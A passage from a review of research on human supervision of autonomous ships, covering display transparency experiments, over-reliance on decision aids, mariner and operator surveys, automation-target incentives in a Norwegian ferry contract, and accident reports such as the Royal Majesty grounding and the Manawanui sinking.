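| 1 time in 20 | 59 |
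| 1 time in 100 | 299 |

By this measure, the results from the 16 people who had 60 seconds in the canal rule out a failure rate of 1 in 5, but not 1 in 10. In a realistic test with one incident in each eight-hour watch, 59 successes would take 472 hours in the simulator. Testing the same few operators repeatedly would not fully replace testing more people, because the operators would learn to expect the incident.

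A company could reduce the burden by designing ships that remain safe even if operators fail 1 time in 5, since 14 successes would then be enough. It could also add unannounced incidents to the simulator practice that operators already need, and combine the results with those of other centres. IMO's experience-building phase would be a good time to collect these results, if governments agree on a common scenario and on what counts as a failure.

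## Experiments on displays, explanations and machine advice

People in the canal experiment did worse without decision support, which in that experiment was an on-screen request to take control. The request shows when to act, but not what the ship has detected or why it plans to turn. A collision-avoidance system could also show the objects it has detected, how it applies the traffic rules to them, its planned manoeuvre, the alternatives it rejected and how uncertain it is. Each addition gives the operator another chance to notice a mistake, but takes time to read.

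### One encounter at three levels of transparency

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to add this information in layers. The researchers divided the software's work into the four stages of the Parasuraman model and worked through them in reverse order. The lowest level of transparency shows only the decision, because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The next level adds the analysis behind the decision, and the highest adds the information used in that analysis.

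Their example is a radar screen with another ship approaching head-on. The mistakes in the last column are illustrations.

| Transparency | What the screen shows | A mistake the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The ship will give way with a 12-degree turn to starboard; a line marks its track for the next 18 minutes | The track leads towards shallow water |
| Medium | Also the ship on a collision course in red and another relevant ship in orange, with labels for the type of ship and encounter; where the autonomous ship can manoeuvre in the next six minutes; what it considered in choosing a safe speed | The software has labelled a crossing ship as head-on |
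| High | Also a green circle around every detected ship, with a first classification, and the status of the sensors | A radar echo has no circle, so the software has missed it |

Even the high level would not reveal a kayak that the radar had missed. The operator would need to see the software's detections marked on a camera image to notice the omission.

Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, explains that the list of what to show came from observing and interviewing 11 navigators. The layers described in the 2023 paper include neither rejected manoeuvres nor a confidence level, and other researchers have tested those separately.

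### What 34 navigators understood

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test of these displays. Thirty-four navigators interpreted the information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The researchers used four levels of display transparency and two levels of traffic complexity. In the complex situations, obstacles limited where the ship could turn.

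Navigators were more aware of the situation when the display was more transparent, and their mental workload did not increase. But when the display also showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed navigators down at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on *comprehension*, the part of situational awareness that involves understanding what the information means.

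Operators most need help in complex traffic, which makes the exception encouraging but the slower reading a problem. In the earlier 18-knot example, the operator had only 80 seconds to spare, and reading a fuller display could take up some of that time. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in extending the approach to time-critical work.

The experiment measured how well people understood the system, not whether they could catch its errors. The test scenarios also left out bad weather and technical failures, and the ship never had to avoid more than one other ship at a time.

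A later simulator experiment gave a less favourable result. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, including van de Merwe, tested a different set of layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025). Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve all parts of situational awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. An operator who sees a complete and sensible-looking plan may have less reason to work out their own.

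### Evidence from other control rooms

Outside shipping, the evidence is broader but uneven. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, found in a search of more than 1,500 papers. More than half were military, and none came from merchant shipping. In 12, the participants were not experts in the task.

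Transparency tended to help when people judged a machine's proposals or supervised it and could step in, but the results were mixed when they only monitored it. Workload rose in two of the experiments, so the common worry that more information will overload operators has less support than one might expect.

Where the information appears also seems to matter. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In two, the displays showed the automation's activity beside each component it controlled, and crews performed better. In the third, software ran whole procedures, and separate displays showed its activities. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews in that experiment gained no clear benefit when something went wrong and noticed fewer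 deviations in the plant.

People may have watched the new displays instead of the plant. But the third experiment also used more powerful automation, so it is unclear whether the location of the information or the automation caused the difference. An autonomous ship resembles the third case in both respects, since its software runs the whole voyage and a designer could easily put the software's reasoning on a separate screen.

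### Why this manoeuvre and not another?

A navigator who disagrees with the software's planned turn probably has a different one in mind. A *contrastive explanation* compares the two. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a display that generates these comparisons from the software's calculations.

The software simulates many possible manoeuvres and gives each one penalties for collision risk, breaking the traffic rules, leaving the planned course and so on. It then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the display finds the penalty that the chosen manoeuvre reduces most compared with the alternative, and describes it in a short sentence.

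The numbers here are invented, and the real system has seven costs rather than three. The encounter is the head-on one from the radar screen.

| Cost | Turn to starboard (chosen) | Keep course | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Leaving the route | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 40 | 20 |

The starboard turn's biggest advantage over keeping course is 28 points on collision risk, so the display would give the safer passing distance as the reason for the turn. Its biggest advantage over turning to port is 12 points on following the rules, so the display would cite the rule on head-on encounters, which requires a turn to starboard. The display would not mention that the port turn stays slightly closer to the route.

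This keeps the text short, but the operator sees only reasons in favour of the software's choice. The software can always show such a reason, because a manoeuvre with a lower total cost than an alternative must have a lower cost on at least one item. If the software has overlooked a ship, the costs are wrong, but the explanation looks just as neat. A display could reduce the problem by also showing the strongest point against the chosen manoeuvre.

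Jose and colleagues tested their display on four experienced officers, who watched videos of four encounters and could pause and rewind them. The officers found the explanations most useful when several ships were nearby, though the explanations added to the workload. In an encounter with two ships approaching head-on, three of the four officers rejected the software's proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break a traffic rule. The study could not show whether the explanations would help anyone notice a real mistake, because it did not score the officers' decisions and its simulated software knew the exact position of every ship.

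### Assistants that interpret camera images

Christensen and colleagues built a vision-language system to keep a boat safe until an operator takes over. The system also describes the hazard it has detected. They tested it on ten harbour scenes each with a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water and an unfamiliar sign.

The researchers first measured how well different models described the danger. They had another AI model grade each answer against a description written by people. Half of the grade was for recognising the hazard, a quarter for explaining why it mattered and a quarter for recommending a sensible response. A model that took 5.7 seconds averaged 0.83 out of 1, and one that took 30 seconds averaged 0.87.

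Choosing a path was harder. For each scene, at least 11 people marked which possible paths they considered acceptable. The best model took about 16 seconds, and its choice was acceptable in 68% of the scenes. Always taking the path furthest to starboard would have been acceptable in 50%, and always holding position in 45%. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap: 52% to 80% for the model and 35% to 65% for the starboard rule.

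In the fire scenes, a simulated boat followed the chosen path at one knot. On average, it was 0.3 metres closer to the fire after 10 seconds than at the start, and 3.5 metres further away after a minute. The system kept the boat from getting much closer to the fire while the operator caught up, but it did not quickly move the boat out of danger.

The errors are more worrying for oversight than the average scores. The models often missed small or distant cues, and about 64% of the answers about diver's flags scored in the bottom quarter of all answers. Some of these answers recommended slowing down or keeping clear even though the model had not identified the hazard. An operator who read only the recommendation could easily think the software had interpreted the scene correctly.

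In the team's five runs on the water, the researchers raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path before the operator took control. The runs did not compare operators with and without the assistant, but they did produce several requests for the display:

- It should always be obvious who or what is in control.
- The hazard should be marked in the camera image, so that the operator need not look back and forth between image and map.
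- Text should be short.
- The display should show when the system last detected the hazard.

All five runs used the same situation, so this is a list of things to test rather than a standard. There is little else to draw on. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, by Saghafian, Park and colleagues, reviewed eight publications from 2013 to 2025 and concluded that both research and practice lag behind the technology.

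These tests used models from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores probably understate what a new system could do. Researchers are also moving beyond single images. *WaterVideoQA* (2026) uses video, and *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026) covers finding a target described in words. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder for an operator to spot because the surrounding text would be more convincing.

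### Talking to the ship, and to other ships

Language models also let people give a ship instructions in ordinary sentences. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work on planning missions by conversation, in which the operator explicitly had the role of master. Conversation is a natural way to set goals, and the operator can check the resulting plan on a chart before the ship leaves. Conversation is less suitable in an emergency, when typing a question and reading the answer could take longer than looking at a radar plot.

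Hodne, Skåden and colleagues proposed in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* (2024) that an autonomous ship should answer radio calls from other ships and shore stations itself. Other mariners could ask about its status, decisions and intentions, and the operator would have fewer calls to handle. In a simulator study of the idea, people trusted the artificial voice less than a human officer. According to Christensen and colleagues, the study argued that the voice should be more closely connected to the navigation software and that the remote operations centre should keep overseeing it.

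The connection matters because a language model can generate a fluent message saying the ship will pass astern while the navigation software plans a different manoeuvre. The operator could also miss information if software answers the radio. In the example watch, a radio call revealed the freighter's steering failure, so software that answered such a call would have to pass the news to the operator at once.

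SWZ Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025) reports that the company Marine AI was to run sea trials off Plymouth and Portsmouth of a system that understands and generates speech. A useful trial would record how often the system misheard or misinformed another ship, and whether the conversations sounded natural.

### When the advice is wrong

Experimenters can measure over-reliance by giving people bad advice and counting how often they follow it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two online experiments that did this with psychology students. Each student steered a ship on a simple screen, and a decision aid recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. After each encounter, they saw a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules.

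In the first experiment, 72 students were told beforehand what the aid took into account, including the traffic rules. The aid was right in 28 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. When it correctly recommended a left turn, against the rule the students had learned, 61% followed it, compared with 48% in an earlier study where the aid did not consider the rules. The students also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time versus 85% in the earlier study.

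The apparent improvement may not be due to the explanation, because the aid had also changed and every group in the new experiment received the explanation. The students also hardly distinguished good advice from bad, following 72% of the correct recommendations to turn and 68% of the wrong ones. The paper's results section reports that the ships passed each other more safely than in the earlier study, but its general discussion reports that they did not. The explanation probably made people more willing to accept surprising advice, but the experiment does not show that they had become good at judging it.

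The second experiment tested a confidence score. Half of the 56 students saw the score next to each recommendation, and the other half saw only the recommendation. This time the aid was right in 24 of the 32 encounters. Students with the score followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. The score also had no significant effect on safety or trust.

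The percentages make it possible to estimate the average student's decisions:

| | With score | Without score |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice rejected, out of 24 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Good decisions, out of 32 | 21.4 | 21.8 |

A student who followed every recommendation would have made 24 good decisions. By this count, both groups did slightly worse than blind acceptance, because students rejected more good advice than bad. Supervision improves on blind acceptance only if people reject more bad advice than good, or if the errors they catch are much more serious than those they introduce. This experiment is a poor guide to how serious the errors are, since students who rejected wrong advice passed closer to the other ship than those who followed it. Trained navigators might also judge advice much better than psychology students.

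It is easier to see why the score did so little when it is set beside the aid's real performance:

| Encounter | Score shown | Advice correct | Students who followed it (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The scores were in the right order but fell within a narrow range, so a recommendation that was always right looked only slightly better than one that was wrong two times in five. Students also followed the aid less in harder encounters, which Pharmer and colleagues attribute to the feedback after each encounter. The students may have learned from experience most of what they could have learned from the score. Remote operators get much less feedback, because a ship that turns unnecessarily still arrives safely, so an accurate score might be more useful to them.

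Asking people whether they trust the system cannot replace this kind of test, because in the first experiment differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed the advice.

### What helps people catch errors

Explanations sometimes help people reject bad advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, participants directed several uncrewed vehicles while software, which was sometimes wrong, recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission. The experiment compared three levels of transparency. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, greater transparency in a task of this kind helped people accept more of the correct proposals and reject more of the incorrect ones, and a similar study found the same. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which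 transparency generally made people working with automation more accurate but also more dependent on it.

The most plausible difference is whether people can check the explanation against something else. In several of the experiments in the review, participants compared proposals with criteria such as travel time, fuel or limits set before the mission. If the explanation for choosing a vehicle is that it is the fastest, a person can check the travel times. An operator can't check a confidence score of 68% in the same way. The score might prompt the operator to examine the proposal more carefully, but it doesn't identify which part might be wrong.

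On a ship, a checkable explanation would point to a particular object or quantity. In one of the harbour runs, the vision-language model reported a blue-and-white flag on a buoy to starboard, which the operator could look for in the camera image. A warning such as "Hazard ahead, keep clear" would not have told the operator what to look for. Pharmer and colleagues suggest showing the predicted passing distance for each possible turn, which would let an operator compare the options. This would work only if the operator could check the predictions against a separate source, such as the radar.

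An operator also needs a way to act on what they find. The slides *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023) list limits of transparency, including information that gets lost among other information, information that is not integrated into the display, and the lack of any means of control. An operator who spots a boat the system missed gains little if they can only accept the whole plan or steer by hand from ashore.

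No experiment has isolated these features on a realistic ship's display. The studies where explanations helped differ from the others in their tasks and participants as well as their explanations, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about which features matter. A direct test would give trained operators the same plans, some of them faulty, with a checkable explanation, a confidence score or neither, and count both the errors they caught and the good plans they rejected. Faults would also have to be rare, because an operator at sea might see hundreds of sound manoeuvres before the first bad one. In the student experiments, between an eighth and a quarter of the recommended turns were wrong.

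## What mariners and remote operators report

Experiments can test only the problems that researchers build into them. People who have commanded ships or supervised uncrewed boats know about other problems, so interviews and surveys can reveal missing information, bad incentives and situations that designers have overlooked. But interviews and surveys are a poor way to predict performance, because mariners may want something on the screen that would not help them catch any errors and, as Endsley found, people are poor judges of their own awareness.

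### Calling the master to the bridge

Crews already practise something close to a handover from an autonomous ship. An officer on watch who cannot handle a problem calls the master, who comes to the bridge without having followed events and has to find out what is wrong and how urgent it is. From the master's point of view, the ship has been running itself until then. Wróbel and colleagues used this similarity in an online survey of 47 master mariners, 38 of whom had received emergency calls, about 11 each on average over their careers.

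On average, the masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for routine calls. The longest emergency estimate was about 10 minutes. Experienced masters did not report being faster than newer ones. The survey also asked about two particular calls. All the questions were answered by 37 masters.

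| Average or number of masters | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive and understand | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Time budget | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Difference | 7.1 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Officer's briefing was effective | 32 | 27 |
| Bridge alarms did not help | 9 | 11 |

In the most stressful cases, masters had about five minutes left on average to decide, give orders and wait for the ship to respond. A master who needed 10 minutes to get ready would have missed the average deadline. The masters took about as long to respond to the stressful calls as to the recent ones, although they had less time. Wróbel and colleagues think masters hurry to every call and judge its urgency when they arrive, because a full explanation beforehand would take too long. Software could improve on this by including the time left in the alert.

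The ratings of briefings and alarms matter most for autonomous ships. In the most stressful cases, 27 of the 37 masters rated the officer's briefing effective and only one rated it ineffective, while 18 rated the bridge alarms effective and 11 rated them ineffective. Someone taking over an uncrewed ship gets no briefing from a colleague and has to rely on what the machine provides. The comparison is a little unfair, because a conventional alarm draws attention to one condition, while an officer can explain what has happened, mention something odd and answer questions. This difference is a reason to design the ship's software to give a briefing, since more alarms would not provide that kind of explanation.

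These times cannot be used directly to design a remote operations centre. They include the walk to the bridge, so in one respect three minutes is too long an estimate for a remote operator, who is already at a console. In another respect it is too short, because a master knows the ship, can look out of the window and has a colleague to ask, while an operator may have been busy with a different ship. The masters were also recalling stressful events that nobody had timed, so their answers cannot replace the takeover times that researchers measure in simulators.

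Some masters in the survey named a fire on board as their most stressful call, but none of them had mentioned fire when asked for the most frequent reasons for being called. An engineer who asked mariners only what usually goes wrong could therefore design handovers for traffic, bad weather and technical faults, but not for fire.

### What remote operators want to know

Lynch (2025) interviewed 11 people for a doctoral thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*. Seven had operated uncrewed vessels, and four knew the field from development, trials or certification. The interviewees talked through an imaginary job in which an uncrewed vessel surveys a stretch of coast, sailing back and forth in parallel lines, while someone supervises it from a remote centre.

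| What operators need | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| The automation's current mode, the health of each system, and whether sensor data are up to date | A display of the vessel's settings and limits, to check that it is staying within them |
| What the vessel will do next | The planned route and order of tasks |
| Several sources on nearby traffic | Radar, ships' position broadcasts and the port's list of expected movements |
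| A replacement for the feel of the ship | An operator ashore cannot hear the engine or sense vibration |
| The state of the sea | The forecast swell was 0.1 metres; the camera showed more, but not whether it was 0.6 or 0.7 |
| The vessel's particular weaknesses | Pushing the joystick all the way forward could overheat the engines |

Operators want several sources of information because each one misses things. One interviewee described fishermen in canoes that had no radar reflectors, did not broadcast their position and were the colour of breaking waves. The interviewee thought the team had detected them more by watching the vessel's path than through the camera. This is a real version of the missed kayak. It suggests that a safety case should not assume an operator will see a small boat just because it is in the camera's view.

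Another interviewee described people getting so used to an alarm that was always on that nobody checked whether the hatch was closed. On a crewed ship, someone can walk over and look, but an operator ashore who has learned to ignore the sensor may have no other way to check.

Lynch sorted the interview passages by subject. About 53% concerned information from displays, documents and surroundings, 32% concerned actions, and 15% concerned knowledge and experience. The subjects people talked about most may not be the ones that matter most. No passage was classed as "severity of problem", probably because the imaginary survey was going well. Like the masters' answers about fire, these answers depended on the situation people had in mind.

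Trials give mariners something more concrete to comment on. Lynch reports that Man and colleagues (2018) found traditional ship's instruments harder to use in a remote centre. Operators had more trouble verifying the readings and compensated with the camera and radar. Karvonen and Martio (2019) found that conventional navigation instruments scored poorly for usability ashore. A copy of a ship's bridge is familiar to qualified officers but lacks the view and motion they use to check their instruments.

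In van de Merwe's experiment with different levels of transparency, navigators liked seeing the software's analysis, such as which objects posed a collision risk and the ship's planned route. This preference is a good guide to what designers should test first, but it is not enough to decide what belongs on the screen, because navigators also needed more time to work through the software's reasoning.

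### Trust in an assistant that was never wrong

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed mariners and nautical students about how far they trusted software that recommends manoeuvres. Participants were recruited through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch.

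Participants saw still images of two encounters on an electronic chart and a traffic display. The first encounter was clear, while the second was ambiguous, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. Participants assessed the situation themselves before seeing the decision of a "maritime assistant", with scores showing how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced it.

Average trust did not change significantly between the two encounters (p = 0.936). This does not show that trust was well calibrated, because the assistant was right every time, and people who trusted it blindly had no reason to answer differently from people who trusted it for good reasons. Everyone also saw the clear encounter first, so growing familiarity could have hidden a loss of trust in harder traffic. A test of calibration would have had to include some bad advice.

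Participants also mostly disagreed that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant's output. The survey therefore provides little evidence of what they would do if they disagreed with the software, which is when trust matters most.

In their written comments, some respondents expected the assistant to give young officers confidence or save time for a deeper analysis. Others feared that the officer on watch "would stop thinking by himself" and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. They also worried about faulty sensors, false satellite signals and encounters in quick succession. The hopes and fears often concern the same feature, since advice that reassures an inexperienced officer can also make that officer dependent on it.

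These worries match Bainbridge's prediction that later generations of operators will lack the skills of the first. But they are not independent evidence that automation erodes skill, because mariners may have heard the same argument in training or read it in the trade press. To measure any loss, researchers would have to test officers before and after months of using such an assistant.

### Telling an attack from a fault

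*Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, a University of Plymouth study by Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones, covers cyber threats, which few of the experiments include. It draws on interviews with 76 people from across the industry, held between April and October 2024. The interviewees included 21 former mariners with officers' certificates and 12 deck cadets, as well as regulators, insurers, shipbuilders and security specialists.

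Participants' main requests included training in how to tell a cyberattack from an ordinary fault. The two can look identical on a screen but need different responses. If a ship's position suddenly jumps on the chart because a satellite receiver has failed, the operator can switch to the backup receiver. If the cause is false satellite signals, the operator needs a position source that does not use satellites, such as the motion tracking that Kvinnesland and colleagues also recommend.

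All but one of the participants thought that a cyber incident on an uncrewed ship would have consequences at least as bad as one on a crewed ship. Some pointed out that an attack on the remote centre could affect a company's whole fleet. Such an attack would also undermine the usual emergency plan, in which the operator concentrates on the ship in trouble while colleagues look after the others. The participant who disagreed argued that there might be no lives to lose with nobody on board, but a collision could still kill people on another vessel, such as a ferry or fishing boat.

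Participants also described a gap between the people who would detect an attack and the person in command. A security team, possibly at another company, might conclude that a ship was no longer seaworthy without the master knowing. That would be an example of da Luz's capability gap. Participants doubted that one person could be both remote operator and cyber analyst, and wanted an analyst to work with the navigation team. A centre could test this arrangement by timing how long a warning from the analyst takes to reach the master.

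Participants thought the master should be responsible for a ship while software was navigating it, but should not have full command responsibility, because the master might not be fully aware of the situation. The Code that was later adopted makes no such exception, so it depends more heavily on the master having enough information and time.

Palbar Misas and colleagues found that interviewees mentioned false or jammed satellite signals more often than any other cyber incident. But the interviewers gave false satellite signals as the example when they asked about threats, which may have prompted people to mention them. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which attack is most likely. The gap between analysts and masters is more convincing, because it follows from how companies would divide the work and does not depend on how many people mentioned it.

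### What Norwegian officers worry about

In the largest of these surveys, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and identified 12 concerns and needs, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026). These include reliable equipment, backup systems, enough crew, and the ability to override the automation.

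Aalberg was surprised that many of the officers worried most about losing their skills. One wrote that crews were getting lazy because they expected an alarm for everything. Another did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres if it failed to take the bad-weather route that crewed ships use. Programmers who worked only from charts and the collision rules could easily miss this local habit.

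Other officers asked who would maintain the equipment or evacuate the passengers. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) explored evacuation through an exercise with a simulated remote operator, simulated passengers and professional rescuers. The scenario combined a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection to shore. The exercise revealed unclear roles and a need for fallback arrangements. Exercises like this identify specific decisions that someone must be responsible for.

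Smaller crews would mean fewer jobs for seafarers, so their demand "Do not reduce staffing" is about jobs as well as safety. It may still be right, but a regulator should check it against the tasks an emergency would require.

### Would a captain hesitate to intervene?

An earlier survey by Aalberg covered 1,789 Norwegian and 227 international bridge officers. Norwegian SciTech News reported that the officers trusted autopilots and similar systems because they could turn them on and off as they saw fit. A ferry contract may now make it expensive to switch the system off.

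The contract is for the Lavik–Oppedal crossing in western Norway. In its tender rules, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration gave price a weight of 60%, automation beyond the minimum requirements 30%, and feasibility 10% (Statens vegvesen, 2024). Companies therefore had a reason to promise more automation before any ferry had sailed. Dag Hole, the administration's ferry director, said in a press release from the winning company, Fjord1, that the agency uses its buying power to speed up change, as it had done earlier with zero-emission ferries.

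Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* describes the resulting incentives. Fjord1 must log every manual override and may have to pay up to 240 million Norwegian kroner in penalties if it misses the automation targets. From 2027, it must run at least 10% of departures, and five consecutive days, without human intervention. By 2034, the targets rise to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days.

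Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, who heads NTNU's Shore Control Lab, fear that this will discourage crews from taking control when a captain merely senses that something is wrong. They expect crews to act when the danger is clear. They base their argument on the contract's terms, general findings in safety research and how crews already respond to contracts, for example by speeding up slightly to keep to the timetable. They did not survey captains about hesitation or test it in a simulator, so their argument is a plausible hypothesis without direct evidence.

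The two kinds of target would probably create different amounts of pressure. A crew could intervene on one departure in five and still meet the 80% target. An unbroken run of days is much less forgiving. Suppose that the ferries make 50 departures a day and that one departure in 1,000 really does need a person to step in. The chance of completing a run without a justified intervention is then

- *0.999²⁵⁰ = 78%* for five days
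- *0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%* for 20 days

The company could try again after a failed run, but a captain on day 19 would know that touching the controls might waste almost three weeks. If the penalties do make captains hesitate, they would probably hesitate most near the end of a run.

The buyer has a reasonable case for setting targets. Without them, crews might steer by hand out of habit, and the public would pay for automation that nobody used. Lee and See's theory of trust also predicts that people who never use a system get little evidence that it works. But if a target includes every intervention, a sensible precaution counts the same as a software failure. Such a target also discourages manual practice, which Alsos considers essential for keeping up the skills needed to take over.

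The contract could avoid much of this by leaving out planned practice and any intervention that an independent reviewer finds reasonable. The reviewer would have to judge each case by what the captain knew at the time, because an intervention that prevents an accident often looks unnecessary afterwards.

IMO's Code gives the master overriding authority, but a captain who expects trouble for using it may wait a little longer before doing so. Researchers could measure the effect in a simulator by giving half the crews a bonus for uninterrupted crossings and comparing how soon each group takes control in the same ambiguous situation. They could also check whether the ferries' override logs show fewer interventions late in a run than early in it, in similar weather and traffic.

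## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators work backwards from an actual failure, sometimes using recordings accurate to the second. Official reports on four accidents are detailed enough to compare what the machine did, what the people in charge believed, what they could have seen, and how long they had to respond. Three of the accidents involved ships with crews, and the fourth involved a test car with a safety driver.

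### Royal Majesty, 1995: a position nobody checked

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

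- *52 minutes after departure:* The antenna cable of the satellite receiver came loose. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from a starting point, speed and heading, and ignores wind and current.
- *The next 33 hours:* The autopilot steered by this estimate while wind and sea pushed the ship off its track. The officers believed they were on course.
- *The last evening:* A lookout reported high red lights, then "blue and white water dead ahead". The second officer did nothing about either report, according to Professional Mariner.
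- *About 22:25:* The ship ran aground.

The autopilot had a safeguard for this kind of error. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the satellite position differed by more than 200 metres, according to the NTSB. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the autopilot was comparing two estimates that both failed to account for the ship's drift, so they continued to agree. The NTSB found that the receiver marked its data as invalid, but the programmers had not designed the autopilot to detect this.

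The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which fixed the ship's position from radio stations on land and could have provided a better check. But according to the NTSB, nobody had set up the autopilot to compare it with the GPS receiver. The ship drifted 17 miles off course in 33 hours, an average of about half a mile, or 950 metres, an hour. At that rate, an alarm that compared the receivers would have sounded after little more than an hour, even at its widest setting of 990 metres. The officers could also have compared the positions themselves, but they used Loran-C to work out where they were only after the ship had hit the shoal.

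### John S. McCain, 2017: steering that was never lost

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. At 5:19 a.m. the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. He ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles. During the transfer, the crew accidentally moved the steering to the second sailor's console too, and unlinked the throttles for the two sides of the ship.

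A destroyer's crew believed the ship had lost steering because the helmsman's controls no longer worked. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* found that steering was available throughout the accident. The crew was running the system in a backup mode that lacked the usual safeguard against an accidental transfer of steering control. Uneven thrust and a brief rudder order from a third steering position then helped turn the destroyer into a tanker's path.

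The ships collided at 5:24, five minutes after the order to split the controls and within three minutes of the turn, according to Singapore's Ministry of Transport. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. Some people on the destroyer's bridge did not realise a collision was coming until it happened, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*.

This is an example of *mode confusion*, in which people are wrong about which mode a machine is in or which controls are active. Orders that would make sense in the mode they have in mind may do nothing or cause harm. The destroyer's touch screens made this more likely. Riviera quotes the NTSB as explaining that touch-screen operators don't get the feedback of feeling a mechanical control move and seeing its position. Professional Mariner reported that the US Navy later decided to put mechanical controls back on its destroyers.

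The tanker's crew saw the destroyer turn and assumed it would pass safely ahead. The destroyer's standing orders required a radio warning if its steering failed, but nobody sent one, so the tanker's master lacked information he needed, according to the findings reproduced by PassageMaker. An uncrewed ship that stops responding to its operator would need to warn nearby ships automatically, because the operator may be too busy or have no working link.

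### Manawanui, 2024: the autopilot stayed on

On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy ship Manawanui was surveying the seabed near a reef off Samoa. It steered with two thrusters that could swivel to push in any direction. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* gives a timeline based on the bridge recorder.

| Time | The ship | People on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | Turns towards the reef, under manual control | The officer of the watch plans another turn before reaching it |
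| 18:13:08 | Goes into autopilot | The officer and his supervisor soon start discussing breakdown drills |
| 18:14:47 | Holds its course | The officer tries to turn right |
| 18:15:57 | Holds its course | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:17:00 | Thrusters push ahead at full power | The officer has ordered full power astern |
| 18:17:20 | Speeds up towards the reef | The captain arrives |
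| 18:17:59 | Hits the reef at 10.7 knots | The captain suggests turning instead of going astern |
| 18:27:40 | Responds to the controls again | The crew has switched off the autopilot |

The ship was travelling at about 6 knots before the first failed turn, and the crew had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between that turn and the grounding. They believed the thrusters had failed, but the thrusters were responding to the autopilot. The manual controls still changed the thrusters' power but not their direction, so each attempt to stop made the ship go faster.

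The first step in the procedure for a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot, which would have solved the problem even though the crew had misdiagnosed it. The ship had switched between manual control and autopilot four times in the nine minutes before the final approach, and had turned normally under manual control, so the officer had not simply forgotten how to do this.

The investigators themselves had to infer the mode from how the thrusters moved. This is a good reason to record the mode directly, and to make it just as clear on the bridge or in a remote operations centre.

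The captain had 39 seconds between reaching the bridge and the first impact. Masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues estimated that they needed almost three minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. Calling a more senior person was therefore unlikely to help unless that person could see at once that the autopilot was on. All 75 people on board survived, but the ship sank the next day.

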